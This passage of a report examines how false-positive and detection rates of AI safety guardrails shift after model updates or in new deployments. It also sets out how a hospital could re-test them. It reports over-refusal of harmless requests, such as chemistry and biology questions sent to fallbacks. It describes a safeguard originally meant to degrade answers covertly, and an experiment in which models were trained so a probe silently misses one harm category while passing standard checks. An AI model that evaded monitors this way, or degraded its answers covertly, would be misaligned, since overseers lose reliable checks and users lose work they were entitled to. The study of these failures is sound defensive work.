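| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
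| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, both instruct | 1.2 | 73.2%, 74.1% | 0.978, 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2, both instruct | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

The first row shows the rise from 1.01% to 15.12% mentioned earlier. The ratio in the table differs slightly from the ratio of these two averages because it is itself an average over many random splits of the data. Detection also rose, as in all ten comparisons where false positives at least doubled. The update from Mistral Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 instead almost eliminated false positives and halved the detection rate. Users would be unlikely to report that drop in detection.

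AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. A previously published test flags a probe as outdated if its AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05 or dropped below 0.70. All 18 comparisons would have passed this test, including the one in which the probe now missed almost two thirds of harmful prompts.

The false-positive rate was more stable with a less strict threshold, as the normal model described earlier would predict. With a 5% target, the rate at least doubled in five comparisons, compared with ten at the stricter threshold. It fell by more than half in one comparison at each threshold.

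The size of the change also depended on which harmless prompts the researchers used to measure it. After the Phi update, the false-positive rate on the ordinary test data rose to 1.2 times its previous level, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many XSTest prompts as before. A deployer who checked only prompts like those used to set the threshold could miss an increase in false alarms for users who discuss sensitive subjects.

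Shire and Kim ran the comparisons in two phases, with very different results:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | six base-to-instruct, one between base models | four between instruct models, five stages of further training |
| Input to the backbone | plain prompt | chat format for instruct models |
| Tokens averaged by the probe | all | user's message only in chat format |
| Data | Aegis 2.0, with two updates repeated on WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix |
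| False-positive rate at least doubled | 8 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| False-positive rate fell by more than half | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Turning a base model into an instruct model may disrupt a probe more than later updates do, but this comparison can't establish that because the phases also differ in input format and data. The two Phase 2 updates that doubled the rate both changed the text around the prompt as well as the model's weights. Shire and Kim describe a parallel study by an anonymous team in which updates to a base model moved a 5% threshold more than updates to a model that had already had further training. That result makes the explanation more plausible, but the cause of the difference between these two phases remains unknown.

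The type of training data also seems to affect the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model for 25 steps on general instructions and, separately, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for making models safer. At the layer where the change was largest, the false-positive rate was 1.6 times its target after the general training and 21 times after the safety training. A developer who trains a main model to be safer could therefore make its probe unusable without changing the probe.

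These results do not apply to guard models that read text. Such models have their own weights, so they give the same text the same score even if the main model changes. Shire and Kim also excluded updates to guard models themselves, because successive versions of Llama Guard differ in their harm categories as well as their weights.

A new main model can still change a guard model's performance by writing different answers. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that Llama Guard 3's F1 was 60% on answers from Llama 2 and 91% on answers from Starling, another chat model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing style, since F1 also depends on how many of each model's answers are harmful.

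### Whether confidence scores keep their meaning

Some applications use a guard model's confidence directly, for example by sending every verdict below 80% confidence to a human reviewer. This works as intended only if the guard model's probability calibration is good. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers divide *N* verdicts into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts, and average the differences:

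calibration error = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where *n*ₘ is the number of verdicts in bin *m*. If a guard model gives 100 verdicts with about 95% confidence and 80 of them are right, that bin has an error of 15 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues measured this for nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. Of the six that could classify prompts, WildGuard had the lowest average error, 14.4%, and the original Llama Guard had the highest, 28.5%. They plotted confidence for four models, and three of those made most of their classifications with over 90% confidence.

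Calibration error varied widely between datasets. Llama Guard's was 9% on OpenAI's moderation data and 68% on HarmBench prompts, while WildGuard's was 34% on OpenAI's data and 6% on HarmBench. A developer who finds either model well calibrated on one dataset therefore cannot assume it will be well calibrated on another.

On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. With an F1 that high, at most about 13% of the verdicts can be wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most about 13 points of the calibration error. The rest must come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence. If an application sent uncertain cases to reviewers, the reviewers would spend much of their time confirming correct verdicts.

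Correcting a guard model's confidence scores may not improve its verdicts. Liu and colleagues recommend temperature scaling for guard models that check responses. This method divides the model's raw scores by a constant, usually to make extreme confidences more moderate. It doesn't change which label is likelier, so a guard model that chooses the likelier of "safe" and "unsafe" keeps the same false-positive and detection rates. For checking prompts, Liu and colleagues had more success with contextual calibration, which corrects a model's general bias towards one label and can change verdicts.

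The guard models in that study are now old, but newer work has found similar problems. Biswas, as summarised by Shire and Kim, found that prompt injection detectors' scores were poorly calibrated on attacks even before the attacks changed. Averaging the calibration error over attacks and harmless prompts can hide this. Shire and Kim also describe a study of probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. Further training of the model mostly shifted all of a probe's scores in the same direction, so their ranking held but the probabilities became unreliable.

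### What published defences report

A deployer often can't tell from a published evaluation how a guardrail performs at its operating threshold. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences for retrieval-augmented generation, including filters meant to remove attacker-planted documents before they reach the main model. Twelve did not report a false-positive rate at the operating threshold, and only one reported a ranking measure such as AUROC.

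Some of these filters come with a target false-positive rate. Kumar and Sahaym ran several on four collections of documents, covering general knowledge, medicine, finance and law. The rates are averages over the four:

| Filter | Target | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1% | 0.3% |
| RAGuard | 10% | 9.8% |
| DRS | 1% | 10.3% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | none | 24.4% |
| Check for contradictions | none | 42.0% |

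RAGuard stayed close to its target rate for removing harmless documents, while DRS removed about ten times as many as intended. Each target rate was set using harmless documents from the same collection as the test, so the test didn't involve a new domain. Kumar and Sahaym had to reimplement some of the filters and corrected an error in their version of DRS before publishing these figures, so the original software might perform somewhat differently.

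Published rates can also be wrong. Xiao recalculated the results for all 21 published versions of the DonkeyRail classifier, and at least one of the two error rates changed for every version. The original software estimated the rates by interpolating between points on a curve instead of counting the items at or above the threshold. For one version, the reported false-positive rate was 50.0%, but a direct count gave 23 of 1,500 harmless items, or 1.5%.

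## What is known from systems in use

Figures from live traffic avoid the main weakness of the tests described so far because they are collected in real deployments. But nearly all of them come from the companies that run the guardrails, and most count how often a guardrail acted, not how often it was wrong. The share of traffic that a guardrail flags also depends on how much of the traffic is harmful, so that share alone can't be used to work out the detection rate or the false-positive rate.

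A low share of flagged messages still limits how high the false-positive rate can be. Suppose that a guardrail flags 0.05% of messages and that one message in a thousand is harmful. The false-positive rate is then at most about 0.05%, even if every flag is a mistake, but the detection rate could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

### Anthropic's refusal rates

Anthropic has published refusal figures for two generations of classifiers, which mainly block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, which has one classifier for inputs and one for outputs. Both were trained on synthetic examples based on a written list of permitted and prohibited content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. These classifiers increased refusals of production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues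 report a refusal rate of 0.05% for the successor.

The two figures are not exactly comparable, although the second looks about seven times better. The first is an increase over the refusals the main model already made by itself, and the second is a refusal rate. Anthropic's users and models had also changed in between.

The newer system's design gives a reason to expect fewer refusals. It is a cascade, in which a second stage checks what a low-compute first stage flags, so a false alarm in the first stage doesn't by itself cause a refusal. If the first stage flagged 5% of harmless exchanges and the second confirmed 1% of those, the system would refuse 0.05% of harmless exchanges.

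Refusal rates can be lower in production than in tests. The 0.05% production rate is half of what Cunningham and colleagues aimed for when they set their thresholds on WildChat. On specialised questions, error rates are higher than in general tests. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness to attack, so Sharma and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry.

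Classifiers can block many of the questions in one specialist field while barely changing the refusal rate across all traffic. If one message in a thousand were a graduate-level chemistry question and the classifiers blocked 26% of those questions, the overall refusal rate would rise by only 0.026 percentage points.

### Harmless requests blocked on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a broader set of classifiers, covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. In Anthropic's own applications, a flagged request is not refused but goes to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

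This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.05%, partly because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests, fallbacks in 5% of sessions could mean that the classifiers flagged anywhere from 0.25% of requests (one in each affected session) to 5% (every request in those sessions). The figure also includes requests that the classifiers were right to stop.

Many of the fallbacks on harmless requests were intentional. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model because it wasn't confident that a narrower classifier would catch everything dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway a "safety margin", and says this margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. A student's question about cell division might therefore count as a false positive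 if requests are labelled by whether they are dangerous, but as a correct flag if they are labelled by the rule the classifier was supposed to enforce. Two companies using these two definitions could publish very different false-positive rates for the same classifier.

Anthropic has since made the classifiers stricter in some ways and looser in others. US export controls had forced it to suspend Fable 5, and when it restored access on July 1, it added a cybersecurity classifier. It acknowledged that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often than before during routine coding and debugging. It published how often the classifier blocked one reported attack technique, but not how much false alarms increased.

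In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier using new training data generated from the revised rules. They also checked that it still generally triggered on harmful content and on research that could serve either medicine or weapons. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

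The 85% fall is a large improvement for users with everyday health questions, but Anthropic gave no starting rate. The share of requests affected could have fallen from 2% to 0.3%, or from 0.2% to 0.03%. Anthropic also didn't publish detection rates from before and after the change, so readers can't tell whether the new classifier is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or also lets more harmful requests through.

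The revised rules could still cause problems for the hospital. Anthropic says healthcare professionals will get more help with clinical tasks, but Fable 5 will still fall back for toxicology. A pharmacist's question about how much paracetamol is toxic for a child is both a clinical task and a toxicology question.

Upgrading to a newer model can also change the guardrail a customer gets. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that Claude Opus 5 doesn't switch to another model on biology questions, while Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's because it is more capable in that field. A hospital that upgraded to Opus 5.5 could therefore see toxicology questions go to a weaker model, even though the same staff were asking the same questions. Its tests of Opus 5 would not have revealed this.

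The page also shows roughly how the classifiers' false-positive rates compare. Anthropic charges customers for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, but only in the categories where it says its false-positive rates are lowest. As of September 2026, these were biology, attempts to copy the model, and the development of advanced language models. This implies that cybersecurity has a higher false-positive rate than any of them, but the page doesn't give that rate.

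### Counts by outside evaluators

Organisations that run benchmarks provided a partial independent check on Fable 5. They counted refusals and fallbacks because they needed to know which model had answered each question. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, collected the results in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026). All date from around the launch, before Anthropic changed the classifiers.

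| Tasks | Share refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for agents | about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

These rates are consistent with Anthropic's figure of less than 5%, because benchmarks contain far more difficult science than ordinary sessions do. The rate depends heavily on the kind of work, so a biology company that had planned for fallbacks in 5% of its sessions would have seen far more. Some of the cybersecurity questions may have asked for techniques that the classifiers were meant to block, so the counts may include some correct blocks as well as false positives.

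Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once including the fallback answers from Opus 4.8 and once counting every refusal as a failure. The score on its overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The lost points come from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5 had refused them, so the classifiers must have stopped at least 37.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

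Evaluators could make these counts only because the system recorded each intervention, but the record was easy to miss. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch to another model appeared in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. Simon Willison, a software developer, described on his weblog a Fable 5 safeguard that was originally meant to make the model less effective on requests related to developing advanced language models, without any notice to the user. After strong criticism, Anthropic apologised and said that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those that the biology and cybersecurity classifiers flag.

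None of these evaluators measured how many harmful requests from real users got through. They would need the traffic, including the requests that the classifiers didn't flag, and only Anthropic has that traffic.

### Long inputs and text the user did not write

The classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files, search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations. Anthropic warns that content the user didn't type can therefore trigger a fallback to another model. Switching back to the original model may trigger another fallback because the flagged text is still in the conversation. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 uses an activation probe on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the input and output. The article adds that cybersecurity fallbacks are less frequent than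 on Fable 5, but gives no rates.

When Kramár and colleagues prepared probes for Google's Gemini, they found that existing designs generalized poorly from short inputs to long ones. One reason is that the simplest probe averages scores over all the tokens. Suppose each of a harmful request's 100 tokens scores 3 and each harmless token scores −1. The request alone scores 3, but a document containing it and 9,900 harmless tokens scores −0.96, almost the same as the −1 of an entirely harmless document.

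Kramár and colleagues' alternatives include probes that use the highest-scoring parts of a text instead of averaging the whole text. This keeps a long document from diluting a harmful passage, but it can also create false alarms. If each harmless passage independently had a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless document of 100 passages would have a 9.5% chance of being flagged. A threshold that works for short messages may therefore be far too low for the hospital's drug reference.

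New designs solved only part of the problem. Kramár and colleagues found that probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as multi-turn conversations and prompts that disguise a harmful request. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, which is good evidence that the problem arises in real products and that Google's engineers considered the solution good enough to use. The published error rates come from test sets, so we can't tell from them how often the probes are wrong on Gemini's traffic.

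### A guardrail that its operator keeps updating

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has published a more detailed account of how its guardrail failed on live traffic and how it fixed the failures. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter guard model that Sangfor put into production on March 30, 2026. Between April and June, the company identified 15 new threats it needed to cover. An automated process produced an updated guardrail that passed the release checks for 14 of them.

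The threats were either new ways to disguise a familiar harmful request, such as rewriting it in classical Chinese, or topics that the guardrail had not been trained to block, such as help with gambling. Sangfor's security staff learned of them from customers, internal attacks on the system, research papers, online forums, and software that looks for groups of unfamiliar messages in live traffic. A bank, for example, might report that the guardrail was letting gambling requests through.

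After a person confirms a threat and supplies at least 30 examples, the update runs in several steps:

1. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new topic, all the harmless examples are close to the boundary, such as advice on how to stop gambling, so that the guardrail can't learn to block the topic as a whole.
2. Another model checks the labels against the description of the threat, and sends faulty examples back.
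3. The guardrail now in production classifies each example eight times. The process keeps every example that the guardrail ever gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and only some of the easy ones.
4. A fresh copy of the base model trains on these examples together with those from all previous updates.

The new version can go into production only if its F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on every earlier threat. If F1 on the new threat is below 90%, the process generates new training data. If the version fails the test but scores at least 90% on the new threat, it gets an extra round of training that penalises missed harm more than false alarms. People take over after a second failure, as happened with an attack in a language with little training data.

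Ming and colleagues give results for six of the threats. Most of the test items came from customers' traffic. The scores are F1, in percent:

| Threat | Original guardrail | After the update for this threat | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
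| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical disguise | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The original guardrail caught only 43% of harmful gambling messages. On role-play, it caught 97% of harmful messages but also flagged 67% of harmless ones, which would have made it almost unusable for a customer running a storytelling product. The F1 scores did not reflect how serious this was, because role-play had the highest score of the six test sets. After the relevant updates, the guardrail's false-positive rates on these two test sets were 1.5% and 1.7%, and it caught about 98% or more of harmful messages on both.

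The improvements also extended beyond Sangfor's own data. On three sets of attacks reproduced from published research, the final guardrail had F1 scores of 92% to 97%. On six general safety benchmarks, its scores ranged from 0.2 points below the original guardrail's to 3 points above. The process took 16 to 24 hours per threat, including about two hours of human work, while Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

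The "14 of 15" figure, however, is a pass rate on release tests and doesn't measure how well the guardrail performed on later traffic. The tests are also less strict than they may seem, because on a set that is half harmful, a guardrail that catches 98% of harmful messages can reach an F1 of 95% while wrongly flagging about 8% of harmless ones. Sangfor's measured false-positive rates were much lower, but the release rule alone would allow a rate of about 8%.

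The second release check has a similar gap because it compares each version only with the previous one. A guardrail could lose up to 5 points on an old threat with every update and still pass each time. The table shows no sign of such a decline, probably because each version is retrained on all the earlier threats.

The checks also can't protect against a threat that nobody has found. During the role-play update, the extra round of training improved F1 on all five threats that Sangfor had covered by then, but F1 on mathematical disguise fell from 73% to 69%. The release rule did not count this loss because mathematical disguise wasn't yet on the list of threats.

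Ming and colleagues also compared their guardrail with other developers' models, and some of those comparisons are unfair. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.9% on false claims about territory, a category that reflects the content rules where Sangfor's customers operate, which Meta didn't build the model to enforce. The result shows that a company in that market couldn't use the model unchanged, but it isn't evidence that the model fails at its intended task.

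### Error rates that online platforms report in the EU

Social networks and marketplaces have used automated moderation for much longer than chatbot companies. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools, and the largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. In principle, readers should be able to tell from these figures whether a filter that works in German also works in Maltese.

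"Rate of error" can refer to several quantities, and the Act doesn't give a formula. Suppose a platform receives a million harmless posts in total. Its filter removes 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are harmless. Users appeal 200 of these 1,000 removals, and the platform restores 150 posts.

| Possible "rate of error" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restored posts as a share of removals | 150 / 10,000 | 1.5% |
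| Restored posts as a share of appeals | 150 / 200 | 75% |
| Wrong removals as a share of removals | 1,000 / 10,000 | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 1,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

All four figures describe the same filter in the same period. None includes the harmful posts the filter missed, so a platform could lower every figure by removing fewer posts. Common reporting templates, which have applied since July 2025, make the reports easier to read side by side, but the rates still aren't comparable if one platform has reviewers check a random sample of removals and another relies on appeals.

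Comparisons between languages on one platform are more reliable, because the platform is more likely to have used the same method for each. They can still mislead if the error rate depends on appeals. If Maltese users appeal less often than German users, or if the platform has few reviewers who read Maltese, fewer mistakes are found and the filter appears more accurate in Maltese. Languages with fewer users also have fewer decisions to check, so their error rates are less certain.

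## Re-testing a guardrail before a new use

The hospital can't use other organisations' figures to predict how often its filter will misjudge pharmacists' questions. It has to find out which conditions of the original test no longer hold, collect its own messages, adjust the threshold, and measure the error rates of both the filter and the finished assistant.

### Checking what the original test assumed

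The car industry has a formal procedure for reusing safety software. A supplier may sell the same component to many manufacturers without knowing which cars it will go into. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics and software, calls such a component a "safety element out of context". According to *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German industry association ZVEI, the supplier assumes what the component will have to do and under what conditions, and records these assumptions in a safety manual. The supplier's evidence of safety applies only to cars that match those assumptions.

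The company that builds the component into a car then has to:

- check that the assumed safety requirements match those of the actual car;
- make sure that every assumption about use is true;
- add another safety measure or reject the component if either check fails;
- meet any remaining safety requirements in some other way;
- follow the safety manual and justify any departure from it.

*Abbreviations and Definitions*, a document from the chipmaker Microchip, likewise makes the company that integrates the chip responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption. At Renesas, another chipmaker, engineers start an impact analysis if an assumption doesn't fit the new context. Some of these assumptions are about protections elsewhere in the system, such as a check that messages between components arrive intact. A guardrail's developer might similarly assume that another filter checks retrieved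 documents for prompt injections.

Developers of guard models publish some of what a safety manual would contain. Meta lists Llama Guard 3's harm categories, supported languages and error rates on its own test set, and the Qwen Team gives the share of each major language in its training data. This information is useful, but it doesn't amount to a list of conditions under which the published error rates hold. The hospital would have to write most of that list itself:

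| | Chatbot company's test | Hospital's assistant | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | a line or two from the user | a question with pages of a drug reference | test with the pages attached |
| Users | the public, in English | pharmacists, in English and Polish | sample both languages |
| Policy | no specialised medical advice | advice allowed, but doses need a source | test the removed rule and the new one |
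| Main model | the chatbot's | a different one | test the output filter on the new model's replies |
| Harmful share | one half | perhaps one in a thousand | recalculate precision |
| After a flag | refusal | referral to a senior pharmacist | decide how many false alarms staff can handle |

None of the six conditions is the same in the new use. The filter may still work well, but the original test is no longer good evidence that it does. A second hospital that installed the same assistant for similar staff would match on most rows and might need only a small sample to confirm the error rates.

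A reused component can also have functions its new owner doesn't want. ZVEI notes that ISO 26262 accepts such functions if the integrator can ensure they are deactivated. For the hospital, the unwanted function is the rule against medical advice. Deleting the rule from a guard model's prompt isn't enough, since DynaGuard-8B kept enforcing deleted rules in almost two thirds of Li and colleagues' test cases. The hospital should therefore collect replies that only the deleted rule would prohibit and check that the filter lets them through.

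### Collecting harmless messages

The most realistic test data come from a pilot in which the filter scores pharmacists' messages but blocks nothing. The hospital should record exactly the text that the filter receives, including attached pages, and protect any patient data in it. People who understand pharmacists' work should then label the messages according to the hospital's policy, without seeing the filter's scores. If the hospital uses some of the messages to set the threshold, it needs different ones to test that threshold.

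The number of messages depends on how precisely the hospital needs to know the false-positive rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that the filter flags none of *n* harmless messages is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, the chance that it flags none of 300 is about 5%. So if the filter flags none of 300 harmless messages, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate of wrong flags is below about 1%. With no flags in 3,000 messages, the upper limit is about 0.1%. In general, the limit is about 3/*n* when the filter flags none of *n* harmless messages.

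These limits apply only if there are no false positives at all. If the filter flags 3 of 300 messages, the estimate is 1%, but the upper limit is about 2.6%. To estimate a rate of about 1% to within *d* = 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002² ≈ 9,500

The hospital doesn't have to label all 9,500 messages, which would be expensive. When harm is rare, almost every message is harmless, so the total number of messages closely approximates the number of harmless ones. Staff then need to read only the roughly 100 messages that the filter flags and count those it flagged wrongly.

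The formulas also assume that the messages are independent. One pharmacist may ask many similar questions, and the filter may make the same mistake on all of them. If each person contributes *m* messages and the correlation between errors on one person's messages is ρ, the sample is worth only about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent messages. With 60 pharmacists, 50 messages from each and a correlation of 0.05, the 3,000 messages are worth about 870. Recruiting more pharmacists would help more than collecting more messages from the same ones. English and Polish also need separate samples, because 300 mostly English messages would leave the rate for Polish almost unknown.

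### Measuring detection when harm is rare

Measuring the detection rate takes much more work, because the hospital has to find harmful messages that the filter missed. Estimating a detection rate of about 90% to within 5 points requires roughly 138 harmful messages. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a random sample would need about 138,000 messages to include that many, and labelling them at one minute each would take 2,300 hours.

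The hospital can save most of this work by labelling a larger share of the messages with high scores. It then gives each harmful message a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection, so that a message from a group sampled at one in ten counts as ten. The estimated detection rate is

total weight of flagged harmful messages / total weight of all harmful messages found

Suppose that the pilot produced 100,000 messages:

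| Score | Messages | Labelled | Harmful messages found | Weight of each | Estimated harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the threshold | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Just below | 9,000 | 900 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Low | 90,000 | 1,800 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The estimated detection rate is 60/80, or 75%. Staff labelled 3,700 messages and found 62 harmful ones, whereas a random sample of that size would have contained about three.

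This method's weakness is the low-scoring group. Even if a sample of 1,800 contains no harmful messages, the full 90,000 could still contain about 150, which would put the filter's detection rate at only 26%. A single harmful message in the sample would count as 50 and reduce the estimated rate to 46%. Sampling by score is therefore efficient for finding near misses, but not for finding harmful messages that the filter scores low.

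The hospital could use a second detector of a different kind and label more of the messages that this detector flags and the filter doesn't. It must still give every message some known chance of selection, or it can't calculate the weights.

The hospital can also ask pharmacists and security staff to write harmful messages, such as requests for help with stealing opioids or hiding a dosing error. Some of these should be worded like professional enquiries, which guard models often missed in Zhao and colleagues' tests. This method quickly produces enough examples of each type, but the detection rate may differ for real messages, which may be easier or harder to detect than invented ones.

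### Resetting the threshold

If the filter flags too many harmless messages, the simplest repair is to choose a new threshold from their scores. *Beyond AUROC* defines the threshold for a target false-positive rate α as a quantile of the scores *s*(*x*) in a set *C* of harmless messages:

threshold = *Q*₁₋α { *s*(*x*) : *x* in *C* }

For a target of 1%, the threshold is the score that about 1% of the harmless messages exceed. With 1,000 harmless messages, it is close to the tenth-highest score.

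Because so few messages determine the threshold, the true false-positive rate can differ from the target. If the hospital uses the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, the true rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With the fiftieth-highest of 5,000, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. A hospital that wants 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 1% needs a stricter threshold, such as the fifth-highest of 1,000 scores or the highest of 300.

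Shire and Kim tested resetting the thresholds of probes whose operating points had moved after backbone updates. They ran 1,000 harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold from the scores. In all nine comparisons in their first phase, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%. Reusing the stored prompts that had set the old threshold worked about as well as using new prompts from the same source. The averages come from many random splits of the data, so a deployer who resets a threshold once can expect more variation.

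Resetting the threshold does not always restore detection to its level before an update. The Mistral-7B update that raised false positives to 15% also raised the detection rate from 40% to 79%. Resetting the threshold then lowered detection to 35%, so the apparent improvement had come entirely from flagging more of everything. On a second dataset, detection was 71% before the same update and 63% after the update and a reset. In the other seven comparisons, detection stayed close to its original level or rose.

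Shire and Kim changed the backbone but kept the same kind of prompts, whereas the hospital's messages are a new kind. Resetting the threshold on the chatbot company's stored prompts would give the intended false-positive rate for chatbot users, but not for pharmacists. Shire and Kim also describe an anonymous team's study in which resetting worked only with prompts from the population used to validate the threshold.

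One way to avoid labelling is to choose a threshold that flags the same share of traffic as before. Shire and Kim found that this works if the share of harmful prompts stays the same. When that share rose from 1% to 5%, the method set the threshold too high. The false-positive rate fell to less than a third of its target, and the probe caught only 20% to 32% of harmful prompts. At the hospital, the method would set the threshold too low. The chatbot filter flagged 48.5% of a test set in which half the prompts were harmful, so matching that share would block almost half of the pharmacists' messages.

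The messages used to reset the threshold must be harmless, and the hospital should restrict who can change them. Harmful messages added by mistake or by an attacker can raise the threshold and let more harmful messages through.

A single new threshold can also meet the target on average while flagging too many harmless messages in Polish. The hospital could set a separate threshold for each language, but it would then have to check that flagging fewer Polish messages didn't make the filter miss too many harmful ones.

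### Measuring each type of harm separately

After resetting the threshold, the hospital has to measure detection again. *Beyond AUROC* recommends reporting the detection rate for each type of attack at a low false-positive rate, because its detectors missed nearly all of some types while catching most of others. For the hospital, the relevant types might include drug theft, deliberate poisoning, privacy violations and attempts to get around the assistant's safeguards.

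A small set of labelled prompts is enough to reveal a large drop in detection. Shire and Kim trained 30 versions of a model to make a probe miss more prompts in one category of harm. In every version, the overall false-positive rate stayed within a factor of 1.5 of its level after a normal update, and AUROC fell by less than 0.05. But in eight of the versions trained with the stronger of two settings, detection in the target category fell by at least 10 points, even after they reset the threshold. They identified all eight by comparing detection before and after the update on 47 to 99 labelled prompts per category.

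The researchers designed the check after seeing the attack results, and no attacker tried to evade it. Its estimates of the drop were within a factor of 1.5 of the true loss in only five of nine cases. With 50 examples of drug theft, the hospital could notice that detection had collapsed, but an estimated detection rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

### Testing the complete assistant

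Ray's tests of whole agent tasks showed that a filter's error rates may not predict how it affects the finished product. The main model may also refuse some harmful requests without the filter. The hospital should therefore run complete tasks several times with the filter on and off, and count how often pharmacists get a usable answer and how often the product gives dangerous help.

These tests should include cases in which the filter gives no usable verdict, which Young found with one guard model. The hospital has to decide whether the assistant should block the request or answer it in such cases, then check that it behaves as chosen. The hospital has to make and check the same decision for cases in which the guard model takes too long or the drug reference exceeds the model's length limit. If the software cuts off the end of a long input, the filter might never receive the pharmacist's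 question.

Some requirements may be easier to enforce outside the guard model. For instance, an ordinary program could check whether a reply that recommends a dose links to the drug reference. The guard model would then only need to check whether the reference supports the recommendation.

The hospital should also test what happens after a flag. If pharmacists send 2,000 messages a day, a false-positive rate of 1% means about 20 needless referrals, and a rate of 4% means about 80. A senior pharmacist might manage 20 but start approving cases without reading them at 80. An eight-second delay while a guard model reasons may be acceptable for a routine question but not in an emergency.

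### Resetting, retraining or replacing the filter

Before looking at the results, the hospital should write down the error rates it will accept. It might require the filter to block no more than 1% of harmless messages in either language and catch at least 90% of each serious type of harm. It can then use its labelled messages to check whether any threshold meets both limits.

| Result on local data | Sensible response | Example from earlier tests |
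|---|---|---|
| Another threshold meets both limits | reset the threshold | Qwen3Guard ranked regulatory violations well but caught few at its default threshold |
| No threshold works, but local examples improve the ranking | retrain the filter | Schwarz's classifiers separated harmful from legitimate requests after training on similar pairs |
| Scores hardly distinguish harmful from harmless messages | retrain or replace the filter | OpenAI's moderation service on Burmese prompts |
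| The correct verdict depends on information the filter doesn't receive | add that information or another check | Ray's identical instructions from users and from tool outputs |

Retraining takes more work than resetting because it needs examples of harmful and harmless messages under the new policy. It can also weaken detection of older types of harm, so the test has to include them. The final test can't reuse the retraining messages. A replacement filter has to go through the whole procedure again.

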